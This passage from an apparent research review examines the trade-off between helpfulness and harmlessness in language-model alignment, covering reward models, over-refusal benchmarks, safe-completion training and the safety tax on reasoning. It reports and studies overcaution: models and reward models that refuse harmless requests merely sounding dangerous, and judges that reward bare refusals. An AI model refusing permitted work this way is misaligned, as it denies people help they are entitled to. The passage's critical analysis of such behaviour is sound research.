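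The data collection made this worse. Because crowdworkers always chose the more harmful reply, the data contained no examples of sophisticated answers to dangerous requests after the first turn. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the user out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, so at least some of the lost helpfulness was due to the training mixture.

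### Interference in small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on HH-RLHF. They trained some on only helpfulness data, some on only harmlessness data and some on both. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent on two tests where random choices would score 50. AlpacaEval compares good answers with weaker ones, and the adversarial part of LLMBar pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that looks appealing.

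| Training data | AlpacaEval, easy | LLMBar, manually written adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 17.8 | 65.5 |
| Helpfulness | 87.4 | 20.7 |
| Both | 88.4 | 20.9 |

The harmlessness models were also tested on whether they favored an answer or a refusal. They had learned to favor refusals largely regardless of the request, and were right on 98.7% of the requests that deserved a refusal but on only 5.8% of the harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous.

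Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that models trained on both objectives often underperform models trained on only one. But on their 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged less than one percentage point below the helpfulness models. They fell far behind only on tests with appealing wrong answers, where the harmlessness models did well. Tanwar and Atanasova credit harmlessness training with making models robust to such answers. A simpler explanation is that the harmlessness models preferred the less obliging answer on every test, which is right on those tests and wrong on AlpacaEval. If so, training on both objectives did little to reduce the mixed models' actual skill.

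The same doubt applies to the measure of "behavioural retention". Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. A mixed model's score falls whenever it gets an item wrong that a specialist got right, even if the specialist was right for a bad reason.

Their evidence from inside the networks is harder to dismiss. Nearly half of the neurons associated with helpfulness or harmlessness were associated with both, and these shared neurons made up less than 5% of the network. Copying the shared neurons' activations into a mixed model pushed it in one direction when they came from the helpfulness specialist and in the opposite direction when they came from the harmlessness specialist. The two objectives therefore compete for the same parts of a small network, but Bai and colleagues' results suggest that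 the competition matters less in larger ones.

### Telling requests apart, and requests that cannot be told apart

Suppose a model estimates the danger of each request and refuses everything above a threshold. If its estimates for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, a threshold that lets through 5% of the harmful requests also blocks 36% of the harmless ones. If the curves are three standard deviations apart, a threshold that lets through the same 5% blocks 9% of the harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

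Learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones cannot help when a legitimate user and a malicious one send the same words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) calls such requests dual-use. One example asks for the electrical current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, from 25 metres away. The user might be planning a fireworks display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, gave a full technical answer, but it refused a request for the same information that was worded slightly more suspiciously.

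Some conflict remains unavoidable, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1% of the people who send a request mean harm. A full answer is worth 1 to each legitimate user and does 200 units of damage when the user is malicious, so its expected value is $0.99 - 2 = -1.01$. A general overview is worth 0.6 and does 10 units of damage, for an expected value of $0.594 - 0.1 \approx 0.49$. The overview is better than either a full answer or a refusal worth nothing, but each legitimate user still gets 0.4 less than from a full answer, and only more information about who is asking could recover that loss.

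### Wrongful refusals by current models

Most over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model can tell harmless prompts from the harmful ones they resemble. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites, including 5,914 benign prompts from over-refusal benchmarks, and sent each prompt once to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted a reply as a refusal only if judges from two different model families both called it one. The models had little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal suites.

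That is good evidence that caution about alarming words is largely avoidable. It does not show how the models handle dual-use requests. The refusal counts also exclude prompts blocked by a provider's separate safety classifier, although a user with a harmless question would experience such a block as a refusal.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of refusals and harmful answers, compared five models on two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench. Several models refused far more often on XSTest, whose prompts can sound dangerous but are clearly benign in intent, than on OR-Bench. A model can therefore look well calibrated on one benchmark and overcautious on another.

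The audit also found that wrongful refusal can be measured more reliably than harmful compliance. Two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on rates of wrongful refusal, with a correlation of 0.990, but the correlation for harmful compliance on borderline replies was only 0.356. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but deciding whether a partial answer is dangerous takes judgement. A model that appears to have become more helpful without becoming less safe may therefore look less safe when a different judge scores it.

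### Safe completions in place of refusals

Training a model to choose only between full compliance and refusal makes dual-use requests harder to handle than necessary. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing body of work instead trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed one such method, safe-completion training, and used it for GPT-5. They note that Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also describes preferring the more helpful response among those that comply with policy.

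In the reinforcement-learning stage, one grader gives each answer a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s .$$

A clearly dangerous answer has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however useful it is, and a safe but useless answer gets little. An answer gets credit for helpfulness if it does the task, or if it refuses with a good explanation and constructive alternatives.

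Multiplying the two scores can rank a compromise highest when no weighted sum would. In the earlier three-answer example, the partial answer scored 4 out of 10 on both objectives, and no weighted sum ranked it first. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, its product is 0.16, while full compliance and refusal both get zero. Complying half the time and refusing half the time also gets zero, because the scores are multiplied separately for each answer.

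Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models similar to o4-mini. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, although those models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded safety as pass or fail and helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the matched pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, which the researchers attribute to less severe failures. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones.

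The large gain on malicious prompts depends on what counts as help. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively while still withholding the harmful content. Under the BeaverTails definition, which ignores consequences, the gain would probably be much smaller. The improvement on dual-use prompts is better evidence, because the model became safer on them without becoming less helpful.

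People reached similar conclusions. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

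The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader, rather than human reviewers, rated the potential harm of each unsafe answer. It judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the matched pair, safe completions were about as safe as refusals on these prompts and roughly half a point more helpful. OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

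### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at harmless tasks. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning training had made the models less safe, and later safety training restored safety but lowered their accuracy. After training on DirectRefusal, a dataset of refusals, reasoning accuracy fell by 15.16 percentage points for DeepSeek-32B and 14.64 for LIMO. A second dataset, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

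*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, so there is no tax if the model reasons at least as well afterwards. A correct solution to an algebra problem is both helpful and harmless, so any loss on such problems must come from how training changes the model rather than from the request itself.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss of reasoning accuracy to the training examples. Another model or a person usually writes them, so their reasoning differs in style from that of the model being trained. The researchers rewrote the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% on R1-ACT, while maintaining safety. The loss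 of accuracy grew with the mismatch between the examples and the model's own output, which supports the explanation.

Sun and colleagues offer a complementary explanation, that safety gradients overlap with parameter directions that general abilities depend on. The results of their projection method, described earlier, are consistent with this. Model size also matters. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on standard language tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did about as well as before when it contained some.

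### How often the labels disagree

In BeaverTails, 53.83% of pairs have opposite labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, which is the clearest published figure for how often the two conflict. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* also counts disagreements in HelpSteer, a dataset about the quality of answers. At least two objectives disagreed on 11.86% of pairs with three objectives, and on 17.94% with five.

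Other methods of counting give very different results. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found disagreement in 50% to 60% of its pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 58% to 80% of those from HelpSteer. It used reward scores instead of the recorded labels. Its method for choosing informative pairs also tends to pick those on which the objectives disagree, so these figures do not estimate how common disagreement is in the full datasets.

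HH-RLHF has only one label per pair. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses an extended version that adds the missing labels, which would make it possible to count how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

Some disagreements between helpfulness and harmlessness labels are labelling errors. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes a PKU-SafeRLHF prompt about concealing a licence plate to steal petrol. The answer marked as safer suggests a better way to hide the plate, while the rejected answer does not help with the crime. A correct harmlessness label might or might not have agreed with the helpfulness label, but the recorded one pushes the model towards helping with the theft.

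Li and colleagues tested whether opposite labels harm training by building training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs had opposite labels. The trade-offs worsened as that share rose. At 90%, one method barely improved on the untrained model. It trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters, so opposite changes would largely cancel. However, removing the disagreements left the finished models covering a narrower range of trade-offs.

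Opposite labels need not reflect an unavoidable conflict, because a request may have a good answer even when both recorded answers are bad in different ways. To find such answers, Li and colleagues had the model write, criticise and revise new ones, and kept those that scored higher than both original answers on both objectives under the model's own implicit rewards. Training on these answers raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 and 3.0, respectively.

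### The angle between the gradients

Measurements of the angle between the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients are much scarcer than counts of labels. Vári-Kakas and colleagues show a harmlessness gradient opposing four others, but as an illustration rather than a measurement. It is hard to find a study that measures the angle between the gradients of the two preference losses across a whole language model and tracks it through training.

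*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures something close to it. An attention head is a component that lets a language model draw information from other parts of the text. For each head $h$, the paper computes a safety gradient from harmful prompts and a utility gradient from general benchmarks, and defines the conflict as

$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\mathrm{safe}}(h),\, g_{\mathrm{util}}(h)\big)}{2}.$$

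This measure is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. The utility gradient comes from benchmark tasks, so the measure does not use the angle between the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. The gradients can also conflict in one head without conflicting overall, because the inner product for the whole model is the sum over its parts. For example, if one head contributes −1 and the rest contribute +5, the total is still positive.

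*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares directions in parameter space that represent the two preferences after training. The cosine similarity between them was consistently positive but moderate, and the trade-off between the objectives was small. This suggests that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness change the parameters in partly similar ways. But these directions reflect only the overall result of training, so the gradients could still have conflicted at many individual steps.

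Measuring the angle directly would require some care. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies a different fine-tuning problem, notes that even related directions have a small cosine in a space of about $10^{10}$ dimensions. It therefore interprets cosines by their sign and by comparison with matched controls rather than by a fixed threshold.

Sampling noise brings the measured cosine even closer to zero. If noise accounts for 90% of each gradient's squared length and is independent between the two, a true cosine of −0.5 will appear as about −0.05. Computing both gradients from the same answer pairs correlates their noise, because pairs with opposite labels contribute opposite gradients at the first DPO step. With 53.83% disagreement and contributions of similar length, noise alone would give a cosine of about $0.4617 - 0.5383 \approx -0.08$,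 even if the true gradients were perpendicular. Using separate random batches for the two objectives would avoid this bias.

### How measurement creates or hides a trade-off

Scoring helpfulness on harmful prompts can create a large trade-off by definition, because complying with a dangerous request can count as both helpful and harmful. In Li and colleagues' GAPO experiments, much of the gap between the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of the model specialized for helpfulness could come from obeying such requests, since the underlying helpfulness labels did not account for the consequences.

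How large the trade-off appears depends on the mix of test prompts. Suppose two models both score 8 out of 10 for helpfulness on ordinary prompts. On harmful prompts, the permissive model still scores 8 but the cautious one scores 1. If 10% of the test prompts are harmful, the cautious model averages 7.3. If 90% are harmful, it averages 1.7, although its behaviour is the same. Neither average measures whether it refuses the right requests.

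Yuan and colleagues avoid rewarding dangerous help by averaging helpfulness only over safe answers, but this can make a better model look worse. Suppose one model gives excellent answers to 100 prompts, but 50 of those answers are unsafe. Its safe answers average 4 for helpfulness. A second model gives the same 50 safe answers and replaces the unsafe ones with careful partial answers that score 3. Its average is 3.5, even though it is safer and helps just as much wherever full help is safe. Reports of the average therefore need to include the share of answers that are safe.

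A judge that puts safety first, like the one in Chen and colleagues' RACO experiments, can hide a loss of helpfulness. If it considers helpfulness only when two answers are equally safe, a bare refusal beats any useful answer with the slightest risk. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in audio models, instead treats the two goals symmetrically, taking the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of benign requests that it answers. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 70% of benign ones scores 0.79, and so does a model with those two rates swapped, although the second model fails to refuse three times as many harmful requests.

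Narrow measures of helpfulness and harmlessness can make the conflict between them disappear. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* includes a reward for length, capped at 150 words, because earlier work had found that length accounts for most of the gains from helpfulness training. It scores harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language, so a polite, detailed recipe for a dangerous chemical could score well on both rewards.
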